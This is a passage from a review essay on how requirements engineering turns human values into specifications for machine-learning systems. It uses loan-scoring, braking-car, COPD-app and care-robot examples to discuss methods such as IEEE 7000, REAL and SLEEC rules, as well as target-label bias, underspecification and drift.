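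### IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000-2021 is a more formal process, published by the engineers' association IEEE and adopted as an international standard in 2022. A team first describes the planned system, its setting and its stakeholders. It then looks for values by examining the system through several ethical theories and the ethical traditions of the culture concerned.

A team applying utilitarianism asks whom the system benefits and harms, and at the bank it would consider the seasonal workers who were refused. With virtue ethics, the team considers people's character. For example, a clerk who reads out the software's answers for years may stop using her own judgement. With duty ethics, the team might identify an obligation to tell applicants honestly why the bank refused them. A survey of applicants could easily miss the effect on the clerk, so the theories have some practical use even for a team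 with no interest in philosophy.

The team groups these effects by the value they concern, ranks the groups and derives "ethical value requirements" from them. These requirements can be organisational as well as technical. For example, to preserve clerks' judgement, the bank might let them refer a refusal to a senior colleague, which needs a change in procedure and perhaps an extra button. The team then uses risk analysis to identify what could violate each requirement and how the system must prevent it. The main record is a value register, which links the values to the requirements derived from them so that an outsider can follow the reasoning.

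Under value-based engineering, a method built on the standard, an organisation should also be willing to abandon a system if it cannot resolve the ethical concerns. This addresses the question about the battery cage, which the value hierarchy does not cover.

### Whether to start from a list

Analysts often use a general list of values as a checklist or to sort what people tell them. The best known is by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten values that people in many countries recognise: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Privacy is not among the ten, but it is on a list of 13 that Friedman and colleagues chose for technology, which also includes trust, autonomy, accountability,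 courtesy and calmness.

Critics object that a fixed list imposes its authors' values, because analysts tend to find the values it names. Friedman and colleagues partly support this objection. They write that many of their 13 values depend on two schools of moral philosophy, one based on duties and the other on consequences, and that the list leaves out others, such as loyalty, compassion and harmony. If a loan applicant wants to support her parents out of loyalty, an analyst using the list might record "human welfare" and miss her sense of obligation. Friedman and colleagues call the list an incomplete heuristic, but a team with a deadline may treat it as complete.

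Defenders of lists reply that people find it hard to name their values unaided. Friedman and colleagues accept that people have concepts on which they "cannot directly reflect", and recommend asking about concrete situations. They imagine an older person who explains a good deal about privacy without using the word. She dislikes a video system that lets her family check on her. Asked why, she says she doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why again, she says that she might have a new friend who is none of their business.

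The example shows that people need a prompt, but the prompt doesn't have to be a list. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, agree that values are often tacit, and so argue against fixed categories. They had people play role-playing games that involved moral decisions, and a language model wrote a narrative profile of each player from their choices and reasons. Such a profile may well be truer to the person than a label, but it is harder to turn into a requirement, and a bank can't arrange a game for every applicant. De Ninno and colleagues acknowledge that fixed categories are useful for large-scale and comparative work. It seems sensible for an analyst to ask about situations first, then use a list to check for anything nobody mentioned.

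### Value-critical systems

*Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues, June 2026) argues that existing methods still don't connect values to software well enough. It defines a value-critical system, such as credit scoring, as one in which alignment with stakeholders' values is central to its "design, operation, and acceptance".

They criticize software quality models such as ISO/IEC 25010, a standard set of properties that includes security and safety. These properties can support values, as security supports privacy, but the model doesn't record which values they are meant to support. A team that simplifies an interface to make it more accessible might remove information that some users with particular needs depend on. The loan software could be secure, fast and reliable and still refuse every ski instructor who applies.

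Their other main target is value sensitive design. They consider it effective at eliciting values but say that it lacks concrete mechanisms for making them operational, that is, for turning them into system properties. It also offers little support after release, when people's values may change. Herrmann and colleagues propose five requirements for future methods. Designers should:

1. capture the values of cultures, organisations and individuals;
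2. represent values explicitly and make them traceable;
3. support negotiation over trade-offs;
4. evaluate a system by how its behaviour realises values;
5. keep adapting it as values change.

Herrmann and colleagues criticize quality models convincingly but go too far in criticizing value methods. The cookie project turned informed consent into working browser features, although its designers had to work out for themselves how to do so. Herrmann and colleagues also do not discuss value hierarchies, goal models or IEEE 7000, all of which address the step they find missing. A value register already meets much of their second requirement.

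Their fourth requirement concerns a more serious gap. Van de Poel also writes that there are no good methods for validating whether a design embeds the intended values, and that there seem to be few good examples of projects that handled several values from start to finish and then systematically evaluated the result. Herrmann and colleagues suggest combining measurements of a system's behaviour with surveys and interviews of the people affected, but they have not yet tried their proposals on a real system.

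A tester at the bank could confirm in an afternoon that the software accepts two consecutive seasons of work in place of twelve months in a job. To find out whether the software treats seasonal workers fairly, the bank would have to track what happens to them after the software is released, including those it refuses.

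## The view that the older methods carry over with additions

The people a lending system affects exist before anyone trains a model. The seasonal worker needs her loan and has the same reasons to care about privacy and fair treatment whether a committee writes a twelve-month rule or a model learns a similar one from past borrowers. An analyst can find her with the same interviews and templates in both cases. On this view, learning from data changes how a team builds and checks the system, but the team still has to find out what the system is for.

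Designers can also write requirements for much of a learned system. The bank still specifies in writing who can override a refusal, what the refusal letter contains and how an applicant can correct her payment records.

The strongest argument for the view is that judging whether a trained model has gone wrong requires a standard that doesn't come from its training records. Training lowers the average penalty on those records, and a model could do this well while refusing every ski instructor who applies for a loan. Those refusals count as a failure only under some further requirement, such as that the bank should not turn away people who could repay. Such requirements have to come from people, and the older methods are the best-developed way of getting them. Critics reply that the choice of target label settles much of the matter before anyone writes a requirement. Supporters can accept this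 and treat the label as one more thing that needs requirements. They accept that the older methods are incomplete, but hold that they lack only a treatment of data and models, which researchers can add.

### More questions to ask

The simplest addition is a longer list of questions. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) presents PerSpecML, a list of 59 "concerns" for a team to discuss when it specifies a system with a learned component. The concerns cover the system's objectives, the user's experience, the infrastructure, the model and the data. For each concern that applies, the team answers a question and marks the concern as desirable, important or essential.

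Many of the concerns are technical, such as how long a prediction may take, but others affect people directly. One of these is "forcefulness", which is how strongly the system pushes its user to do what the model indicates. At the bank, it would determine whether a clerk may approve a loan that the model would refuse. One data scientist who used PerSpecML to review a finished project said that the team had considered forcefulness only late in validation.

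Villamizar and colleagues first tried an early version with 68 people, mostly professionals at a logistics company, using an imaginary loan case in which a bank manager wanted to sort customers into good and bad payers. After working through the list, 67 rated the data questions highly relevant and 58 said the same of the user-experience questions. Only six thought anything was missing. Later, six practitioners reviewed specifications of two finished projects, and 14 at the Brazilian retailer Americanas used PerSpecML to specify two new ones. Twelve of the 14 strongly agreed that it was easy to use.

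These results are almost entirely opinions about the list from people who build systems. The roles in PerSpecML are business owners, domain experts, designers, engineers and data scientists. In the loan exercise, the manager made the request and nobody spoke for the applicants. One of the finished projects predicted when an oil refinery would emit smells strong enough to make its neighbours complain. A team could answer all 59 questions about that system without talking to a neighbour. The list includes fairness and possible harm to society, but a team would still need something like the onion model to find the people concerned. PerSpecML therefore works better as a supplement to the older methods than as a replacement.

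### Goals for the training data

In *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems*, Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues (2025) apply goal models to training data. Their four main goals are enough data, good data, well-managed data and ethically acceptable data. Each is divided into smaller goals, so good data, for instance, has to be accurate, complete and representative of the cases the system will encounter. An analyst uses flowcharts to set the importance of each goal for the project, then scores a dataset from 0 to 100. Yamani and colleagues suggest rejecting or improving any dataset that scores below 70.

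They illustrate this with a project that tried to diagnose anaemia from videos of patients' fingertips. The researchers planned to recruit 100 people with a suitable mix of ages, sexes and skin colours. They recruited 80, with too few men, too few people with fair skin and too few with moderate or severe anaemia. Even after they removed some healthy participants to balance the groups, the largest group outnumbered the smallest by 40 to 3. The model missed many cases and was inaccurate for people with fair skin, and the project stopped.

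Yamani and colleagues had set the minimum dataset size at 40, so a team that only counted participants would have seen no problem. The goal model also shows the imbalance. It would be useful in the same way at the bank, where the twelve-month rule kept seasonal workers out of the records the bank now wants to train on. A goal of representative data would prompt the team to notice their absence before training.

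The anaemia project was already over when Yamani and colleagues scored its data, so the example doesn't show that the scores can predict failure. The flowcharts also leave little room for stakeholders. They set the importance of privacy according to whether the data is sensitive, without anyone asking the data subjects. The recommended way to prevent discrimination in the flowcharts is to remove or protect fields such as gender. But Yamani and colleagues cite an Amazon recruiting system that penalised women by picking up patterns in their writing, even though gender was a protected field.

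### Failures as counterexamples

A list or a goal model can cover only what somebody has thought of. Bennaceur and colleagues use testing to look for what was missed. Their framework, REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail), uses the relation D, S ⊨ R and treats each failure as evidence that some part of the relation is wrong.

A team starts with the stakeholders' goals and builds a first version of the system. The next step is to search for situations in which it fails. The world in which a learned system operates varies too much to describe once and for all, so the team describes it as a set of scenarios. The symbol θ stands for one combination of conditions, such as a child crossing from left to right in fog, and D(θ) stands for the world under those conditions. A grammar defines which actors, surroundings and behaviours can go together. A search program generates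 scenarios from the grammar, runs them in a simulator and favours those that end in a collision, late braking or needless braking. A failure has this form:

D(θ), S ⊭ R

In words, the requirement does not hold in scenario θ when the machine behaves as built. The team counts this as a failure only if the scenario is realistic and within the conditions it designed the system for. In the braking example, Bennaceur and colleagues treat 50% fog in the simulator as a fair test and extreme fog as a sign that nobody had stated the limits of use.

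The team then groups similar failures and looks for the condition behind each group. This condition is an obstacle, O, in the sense that van Lamsweerde and Letier gave the term:

D(θ), S ⊨ O and O ⇒ ¬R

An obstacle is a condition that can arise in the scenario and that makes the requirement fail whenever it does, such as "The pedestrian looks too small to the detector." In the older method an analyst had to imagine obstacles, but in this framework they come from tests. This is the framework's main advantage for learned systems.

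The team can respond by revising any of the three parts of the relation.

| Part revised | Aim | In the car | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | D(θ), S′ ⊨ R | Train the detector on more images of children | Add another lender's records of seasonal workers |
| Requirement | D(θ), S ⊨ R′ | Promise gentle braking when the detector is unsure | Promise that a person will review doubtful cases |
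| Domain | D″, S ⊨ R | State that the car is not for use in dense fog | State that the model is only for people with a year in one job |

The last entry for the bank brings back the twelve-month rule under another name. A team can make the relation true on paper by revising the requirement or the domain, without changing how the machine behaves. Such a revision makes a child in dense fog no safer unless something stops the car from driving in those conditions. Bennaceur and colleagues accept that software cannot make these decisions and leave them to stakeholders and engineers. They also don't promise that the process will end, since a repair in one place can cause a failure elsewhere.

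### The braking experiment

The car ran in the CARLA driving simulator, and only its pedestrian detector used machine learning. The detector was the small version of YOLOv5, a widely used image-recognition model, trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 25 baseline runs, it was unreliable for both adults and children. When the researchers held the weather and clothing constant, it detected adults fairly steadily, but its confidence scores for children were never high enough to trigger the brakes. In 50% fog, with five runs for each type of pedestrian, it missed the children every time.

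Bennaceur and colleagues then tried five repairs.

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger detector | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but time per image rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds, and the car still braked late at short distances |
| Retrain on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
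| Retrain on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
| Brake gently from 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| State limits on visibility, thresholds and what the car guarantees | Clearer requirements, with no collision figure |

The change to the braking rule is the best support for this view, because programmers prevented most of the collisions with a few lines of ordinary logic, without changing the learned detector. A car that starts to brake at 30% confidence will probably also brake for things that aren't pedestrians, but the results for this repair don't show how often it did. This omission matters because smooth braking was one of the goals in the researchers' own model.

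The perfect score after retraining calls for more caution. The original detector was trained on photographs, but the 1,000 new examples came from CARLA-BSP, a set of images made with the same simulator as the test. Some of the improvement may have come from the detector learning what CARLA's graphics look like, which would not help on a real street.

The explanation for the larger detector's failure is also doubtful. Bennaceur and colleagues blame the extra processing time, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels only about two centimetres in 1.6 milliseconds. The delay would have to build up over many images to make much difference.

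The experiment suits the method because a simulator shows directly whether the car hits the child. The bank has no simulator to show whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but it could still test some requirements this way, for instance by inventing pairs of applicants with the same finances who differ only in whether their work is seasonal. Bennaceur and colleagues say they have not yet tried REAL on requirements about fairness or privacy.

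The researchers also ran the whole experiment without stakeholders. They set the goals and chose the repairs themselves, and no driver, pedestrian or parent judged which failures would be tolerable.

### Asking people what a system may do

In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, developed two workshops around Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Patients answer 12 questions and measure their blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. A statistical model estimates the risk of a flare-up, and the app then gives advice ranging from breathing exercises to contacting a doctor immediately. Sending people to the doctor too readily adds to the pressure on healthcare, but patients suffer if the app waits too long.

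The researchers first talked to a general practitioner, a practice assistant, a pharmacist and two patients about their dilemmas, and wrote three short stories from what they heard. They then tried the first workshop on three colleagues from their institute, who discussed how the app should behave in each story. The facilitator asked whether the app should take smoking into account. One colleague thought that people who felt judged would be less willing to admit that they smoke, and that the app should not discriminate by lifestyle. Another thought that an app that ignored smoking might treat the symptoms but not the cause.

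The researchers drew ten values from the discussion: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. The participants found it hard to name values, even with a list to help, so the researchers named many of them themselves.

For the second workshop, the researchers chose three of the values (autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare) and used published research to break them down into measurable factors, such as pain, stress and how well a patient follows a treatment. They put each factor on a card with a five-point scale. The participants were a pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD. They picked the three cards that mattered most and ranked them on a board. Then they placed coloured chips on the scales to show which advice was acceptable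 at each level: care at home without medicine, medicine at home, or contacting a professional that day.

Pain was among the prepared cards, but it is seldom the main problem in COPD, so the participants corrected the researchers by adding shortness of breath on a blank card. They also agreed that when two scales led to different advice, the app should follow the more cautious one. They refused to let staff shortages affect the advice, because a shortage should not limit a patient's care. A developer working alone could easily have got all three wrong.

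The refusal was less firm than it sounds, because the participants regarded shortages as uncommon in COPD care, and one pointed out that cancer would be different. A rule that always follows the more cautious advice will also send more people to the doctor, and a participant in the earlier pilot had objected to sending patients there for every cough. The two groups, of three people each, had leaned in different directions on the question that matters most for this app.

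The paper gives conflicting accounts of what the second group decided. It lists the group's final three factors as shortness of breath, lifestyle and following the treatment, but later says the group left lifestyle out because it overlapped with following the treatment. A developer would need to know which account is right, because lifestyle includes smoking, which participants in the pilot had disagreed about.

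Groups this small can show that people understand the cards and can finish the task in two and a half hours, but not what patients want. If one patient in five strongly objected to an app that considers smoking, a random group of three patients would contain no objector about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Neither workshop group was random, and only one of the six participants is described as a patient. Ziegfeld and colleagues fairly describe the values and ranges as illustrations of their method.

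Acceptable ranges are still a promising kind of requirement for a learned system. They limit what the app may advise without specifying how the model calculates the risk. The bank could use them too, by asking applicants and clerks at which probabilities of repayment the software may decide alone and at which a person must review the case. Ziegfeld and colleagues do not settle how to turn such discussions into a mathematical model.

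### Rules that a computer can check

Another group of researchers writes values as rules precise enough for software to check. They call them SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A rule states what the system must do when something happens, followed by exceptions that begin with "unless". Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give examples for a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. Two of them are, in plain English:

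- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When the person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she does not agree to it, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Each rule is sensible on its own. But if the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm then sounds, the robot may have to call and not call at the same time. Software can find this contradiction by working through the possible orders of events. A second tool checks whether the rules together prevent something the robot ought to do. It shows that the robot would never call for an unconscious person, because she cannot agree to it.

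Calinescu and colleagues fix the first problem by shortening the ban on calling to one minute. This removes the contradiction, but it also lets the robot call a minute after the person said no. An exception for smoke alarms would also have removed the contradiction, and it would have respected her refusal for longer. The tool can find the conflict, but somebody still has to ask the person which solution she prefers.

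The second fix applies the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot has to tell whether she is. It might ask "Are you okay?" and use a learned model to recognise a response, in which case the rule's reliability depends on the model's accuracy. The condition "the person is on the floor" has the same problem, because a robot that fails to recognise a fall won't apply the rule about falls. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the proof covers a written part of S and assumes in D that the robot's perception is correct. The example of the braking car shows how badly that assumption can fail.

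Rules can also control a system while it runs. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises and meals. If a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If she has done fewer repetitions than planned, it encourages her instead, and if it has already encouraged her, it asks how she is and what she would like. A separate program monitors the robot and steps in when a rule applies. De Sanctis and colleagues tested the program in simulation and on a real robot, and report that it kept to the rules with negligible delay.

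Because this program sits outside the robot's main software, it could in principle restrain learned as well as programmed behaviour. The bank could add a similar rule that sends a case to a person when the model refuses someone who has worked two consecutive seasons for one employer. A fairness requirement for a learned system could go in such a rule, although the rule would cover only unfairness that somebody has already noticed.

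*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) connects the rules to goal models, so that an analyst can trace each rule back to a value. Its example is a set of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The software translated the goals into rules and found that they conflicted if the patient withdrew consent to full monitoring while the system was tracking her outdoors. The system then had to stop tracking to respect her choice, but also keep tracking to monitor her health.

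Two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to resolve this, with no patient present. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed to make the data anonymous, change how the system transmits it and drop the requirement that had restricted outdoor tracking. The method exposed a real conflict before release, as intended. But the patient had said that she no longer wanted full monitoring, and under this solution the system would keep collecting data without her name on it.

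Calinescu and colleagues call traditional requirements methods "ill-equipped" for AI agents and might object to being placed under this view, but their own process is close to a value hierarchy with stricter notation. Stakeholders name principles, which are turned into rules for checking the finished system. They also propose labelling training data with situations that obey or break the rules, but they don't report an experiment testing whether a model trained this way behaves better.

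### Comparisons still to make

Most of this research shows that a team can apply a method, but hardly any of the studies address whether the method leads to a better system than the team would have built anyway. In the PerSpecML trials, the closest thing to a comparison is that two experienced data scientists at Americanas preferred PerSpecML to the one-page template they had been using.

Bennaceur and colleagues compared their repairs with one another but did not compare REAL with ordinary testing. They say that their results do not separate the effect of the framework from the effect of standard techniques such as retraining. An engineer unfamiliar with obstacle analysis might also have noticed that the car kept hitting children and collected more pictures of them. A fair test would give two teams the same car and the same number of simulator runs, and ask only one team to use REAL.

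The other methods would be easier to test. TNO could repeat its workshop with several new groups of patients and see whether they set similar ranges. Researchers working on SLEEC rules could hide contradictions in a set of rules and see how many an experienced analyst catches by reading. A careful reader might do as well as the software with the robot's three rules, but that seems unlikely with three hundred.

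## The view that learning from data breaks the older methods

Supporters of the older methods can treat the target label as one more thing that needs requirements, but other researchers doubt that this is enough. An analyst can interview applicants and document what fairness means to them, but a data science team then chooses the records, label and formula, usually for practical reasons, and those choices largely determine whom the system helps. If the team makes these choices after the interviews have ended and doesn't see them as questions of value, even a good document may have little effect. Training also leaves part of a model's behaviour to chance, and the behaviour can change after release, so even a well-chosen label doesn't guarantee that the system respects the values in the document.

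### Four choices about values

Four parts of the bank's loan model involve choices about values: the target label, the training sample, the objective and the threshold.

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes how a bank might turn "creditworthiness" into the probability that an applicant misses a payment. The bank could instead use full repayment or its own profit as the label, and it can't tell from its records which label is right. A borrower who pays late twice during a slow winter and then repays everything would count as a failure under the first label and a success under the second, and under the third she might be one of the bank's best customers, because she paid late fees.

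The model learns only from the histories of people in the sample, and the bank's sample leaves out everyone the bank refused. Because the objective is an average, the model can be badly wrong about seasonal workers and still score well overall if they make up only 2% of the records. As before, the threshold sets the trade-off between wrongful refusals and defaults.

All these choices have technical names and ordinary justifications. A data scientist who picks full repayment because it is the cleanest column in the database may not think of that choice as a decision about fairness.

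### A car-finance project

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows a team making such choices. One of the two researchers spent six months working as a data scientist at an American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, called CarCorp in the paper, collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells those details to dealers as "leads". CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

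Some of the staff thought a good lead depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on defining a good lead as someone the dealer could finance, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so the team had too little data. It did have approximate credit scores for about 100,000 people, a tenth of its leads, and market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan. The task then became predicting whether a person's score was above 500, with the score used as a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was itself a proxy for the quality of the lead.

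The two versions would treat borrowers differently. Matching gives most people a chance with some dealer, but it repeats any prejudices dealers have shown in the past. The cut-off might lead dealers to consider people they used to overlook, but anyone scoring below 500 might never reach a dealer, even if dealers had lent to similar people before. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is clearly fairer. The staff never explicitly debated the question, and the outcome depended far more on the available data and the price of more data than on anyone's view of fairness.

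The company halted the project because its models could barely separate people with scores close to 500, so no borrowers were affected. Passi and Barocas chose this case because the choices were unusually visible in it, although they saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects. The case supports the claim that teams make value choices without recognising them, but it is weaker evidence that the older methods fail, because nobody at CarCorp seems to have tried one. The cut-off of 500 came from the business analysts, so the case also doesn't show engineers simply overruling everyone else.

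### A health programme that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect of a target label in a system already in use. American hospitals used commercial software to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the label was each patient's total medical cost over the coming year.

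The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient generally had to be sicker to get the same score.

The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted the cost of care about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The problem was the choice of cost as the label. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor patients' barriers to care, discrimination, and lower trust in doctors. Whatever the causes, a model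 that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably not raise the share that much, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the software was meant to predict.

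The researchers also trained three new models on the same kinds of input, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Target label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
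| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, while the group accounted for about a quarter less of the spending. Whether that lower share of spending is a loss depends on the programme's purpose, which cannot be determined from an accuracy score.

Doctors also reviewed patients with scores above the 55th percentile and could enrol them, but this corrected little of the bias. Of those who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health 26.9%. The bank should therefore be wary of relying on a clerk's review to make its loan model fair.

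When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. These figures concern who gets a high score and don't show whether anyone's health improved.

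This is the best evidence that choosing a label is a form of value specification. It is weaker evidence that learning caused the bias, because a written rule that enrolled the patients with the highest medical bills would probably have had much the same bias. An analyst using a value hierarchy could have asked what predicting cost was meant to achieve, and questioned the label before anyone trained a model.

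Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch a bad label, because the held-back examples use the same label as the training data. More recently, researchers have borrowed checks from social science. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* describes one that tests whether a proposed label also predicts related outcomes. Total cost would have done fairly well on this check, since the patients ranked highest by the cost model had 10.5% of all chronic conditions, compared with 14.8% for those ranked highest by the model trained to predict those conditions. The problem becomes obvious only when someone compares Black and White patients. A team needs stakeholder identification to find out which groups to compare.

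### Equal scores, different behaviour

Choosing a good label doesn't determine which model the bank will get. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on examples held back from training.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and T is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/T, so early case counts can determine that difference but not β or T separately. A disease with β = 0.3 and T = 10 and another with β = 0.7 and T = 2 both grow at 0.2 a day, but at the peak about 30% of the population has the first disease and less than 5% has the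 second. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, so when a program fits β and T to that data, its forecast depends on the values it started from.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in much larger models. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease performed about equally well on photographs from familiar types of camera, but their accuracy varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data.

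They also trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then measured how closely each version's associations between gender and profession matched the real share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had little to do with accuracy. The task evidently doesn't require strong stereotypes, but ordinary testing doesn't rule them out.

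Some other results were less clear. In a similar test on models that classify skin conditions, chance could explain most of the extra variation within skin types, with one possible exception. The models are also several years old, so the effect may differ in size today.

At the bank, two models with the same data, label and accuracy could treat ski instructors quite differently, and the random seed would determine which one the bank used. Both would meet a requirement for 90% accuracy on held-back examples.

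D'Amour and colleagues propose stress testing as a remedy, which means trying a model on inputs chosen to check a particular requirement. The bank's invented pairs of seasonal and year-round workers would be one such test. Stress testing is close to ordinary requirements engineering, and REAL's search for hidden assumptions has a similar purpose. Someone has to know that seasonal workers matter before they can write a test about them. Underspecification therefore undermines the usual way of checking a learned system more than it undermines the older ways of deciding what to check.

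### Drift and retraining

A model can also become less reliable after release because the world changes while the model stays the same. This is called drift. In requirements engineering notation, the domain assumptions D stop being true.

Another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues shows how this could happen. They trained 15 models on the records of about 700,000 American patients to predict kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors order extra blood tests for patients who need close monitoring, so the time and type of a test contain clues about risk. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis, the models, which had originally scored about the same, got worse by different amounts. A hospital might accidentally cause the same problem by reorganising its ward rounds.

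The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on newer records, but those records depend on the old model's decisions. If the bank's first model wrongly refuses ski instructors, the second will have hardly any examples of ski instructors who repaid.

Retraining also replaces the model with another of the many that would score equally well. Ski instructors might do well under one version and badly under the next, although nobody at the bank decided to treat them differently. The bank would have to repeat its fairness tests for every version.

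### Intended, embodied and realised values

Van de Poel, who proposed the value hierarchy, distinguishes three ways a system can relate to a value. Intended values are those its designers aim for. A system embodies a value if they designed it for that value and using it properly promotes that value. Realised values are those it promotes in actual use. The designers of a faulty pacemaker may intend it to promote well-being, but the pacemaker doesn't embody that value. A sound pacemaker does, even if a surgeon's mistake prevents a particular patient from benefiting.

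These distinctions help a team decide what to repair. If a system embodies the intended values but people use it badly, changing how they use it may be enough. If it doesn't embody them, it needs a redesign. If it causes a harm that nobody considered, the designers may have to add a value to the ones they intended. The hospital software needed a redesign because it was worse at finding Black patients with complex needs, even when used properly.

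A system that keeps learning can also stop promoting a value it once embodied. Van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that learning makes AI systems harder to control than earlier technology and more prone to unintended consequences. This applies most clearly to systems that learn continuously. The bank's model keeps the same weights until someone retrains it, so the bank can at least test each version before using it.

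### Value sensitive design over a system's whole life

In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to select tax returns for investigation. To avoid bias, the designers leave out ethnicity, as well as postcodes, which can reveal it. The network may still pick up bias from an unrepresentative sample or from the past decisions of civil servants. Even if the designers prevent this, the network's selections might follow an unfair rule that nobody wrote. Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent, because nobody intended or foresaw it, and opaque, because inspecting the network may not reveal it.

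Umbrello and van de Poel want to adapt value sensitive design to these problems rather than abandon it. They would use seven principles for socially beneficial AI as norms in the value hierarchy. One principle calls for releasing a system in small steps and testing it at each one. They would also have designers distinguish the values that a system must respect from those it should actively promote, and would base the latter on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Finally, they want the design process to continue for the system's whole life, with designers monitoring its effects and changing the system when necessary.

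The last change is the most useful, because it addresses both drift and retraining. Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate their approach with a COVID-19 contact-tracing app. The example shows how a team might apply the approach, but not how well it works.

Much also depends on what the team monitors. A hospital that checked only the software's cost predictions would have found them about equally accurate for Black and White patients, and might have concluded that nothing was wrong. To find the problem, it would have had to compare the scores with diagnoses and blood tests.

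### More recent work

Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, agree that the design of an AI system "cannot be finalized up front" and call for developers to keep adapting the system with the people it affects. They cite a 2023 study by Delgado and colleagues, which found that most participation in AI projects comes after developers have made the core design decisions. This supports the complaint about timing, though a team could address it by involving people sooner.

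Asking sooner is harder when a system is built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other organisations adapt. Elmqvist and colleagues accept that no community could realistically afford to take part in training one, so they concentrate on the systems built on top. If the bank used such a model to answer applicants' questions, another company would have chosen most of the training data and the objective before the bank interviewed anyone. But the bank could give the model written instructions, which resemble a traditional specification more than trained weights do. The argument about target labels therefore applies better to the loan model than to a chatbot.

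Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, show that early work on values can still be useful. Eight Korean Christians kept diaries about their prayers for two weeks. The researchers identified four values from the diaries and interviews, then designed four imaginary AI systems to assist prayer and discussed them with 21 people. Participants often felt that the mere presence of AI made prayer less authentic, especially when it took too much control. A designer could conclude that some kinds of prayer are better without AI, which no choice of label or training data would have revealed. But the researchers didn't train a model, so the study can't show whether a finished system would have respected the four values.

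### How much of this is new

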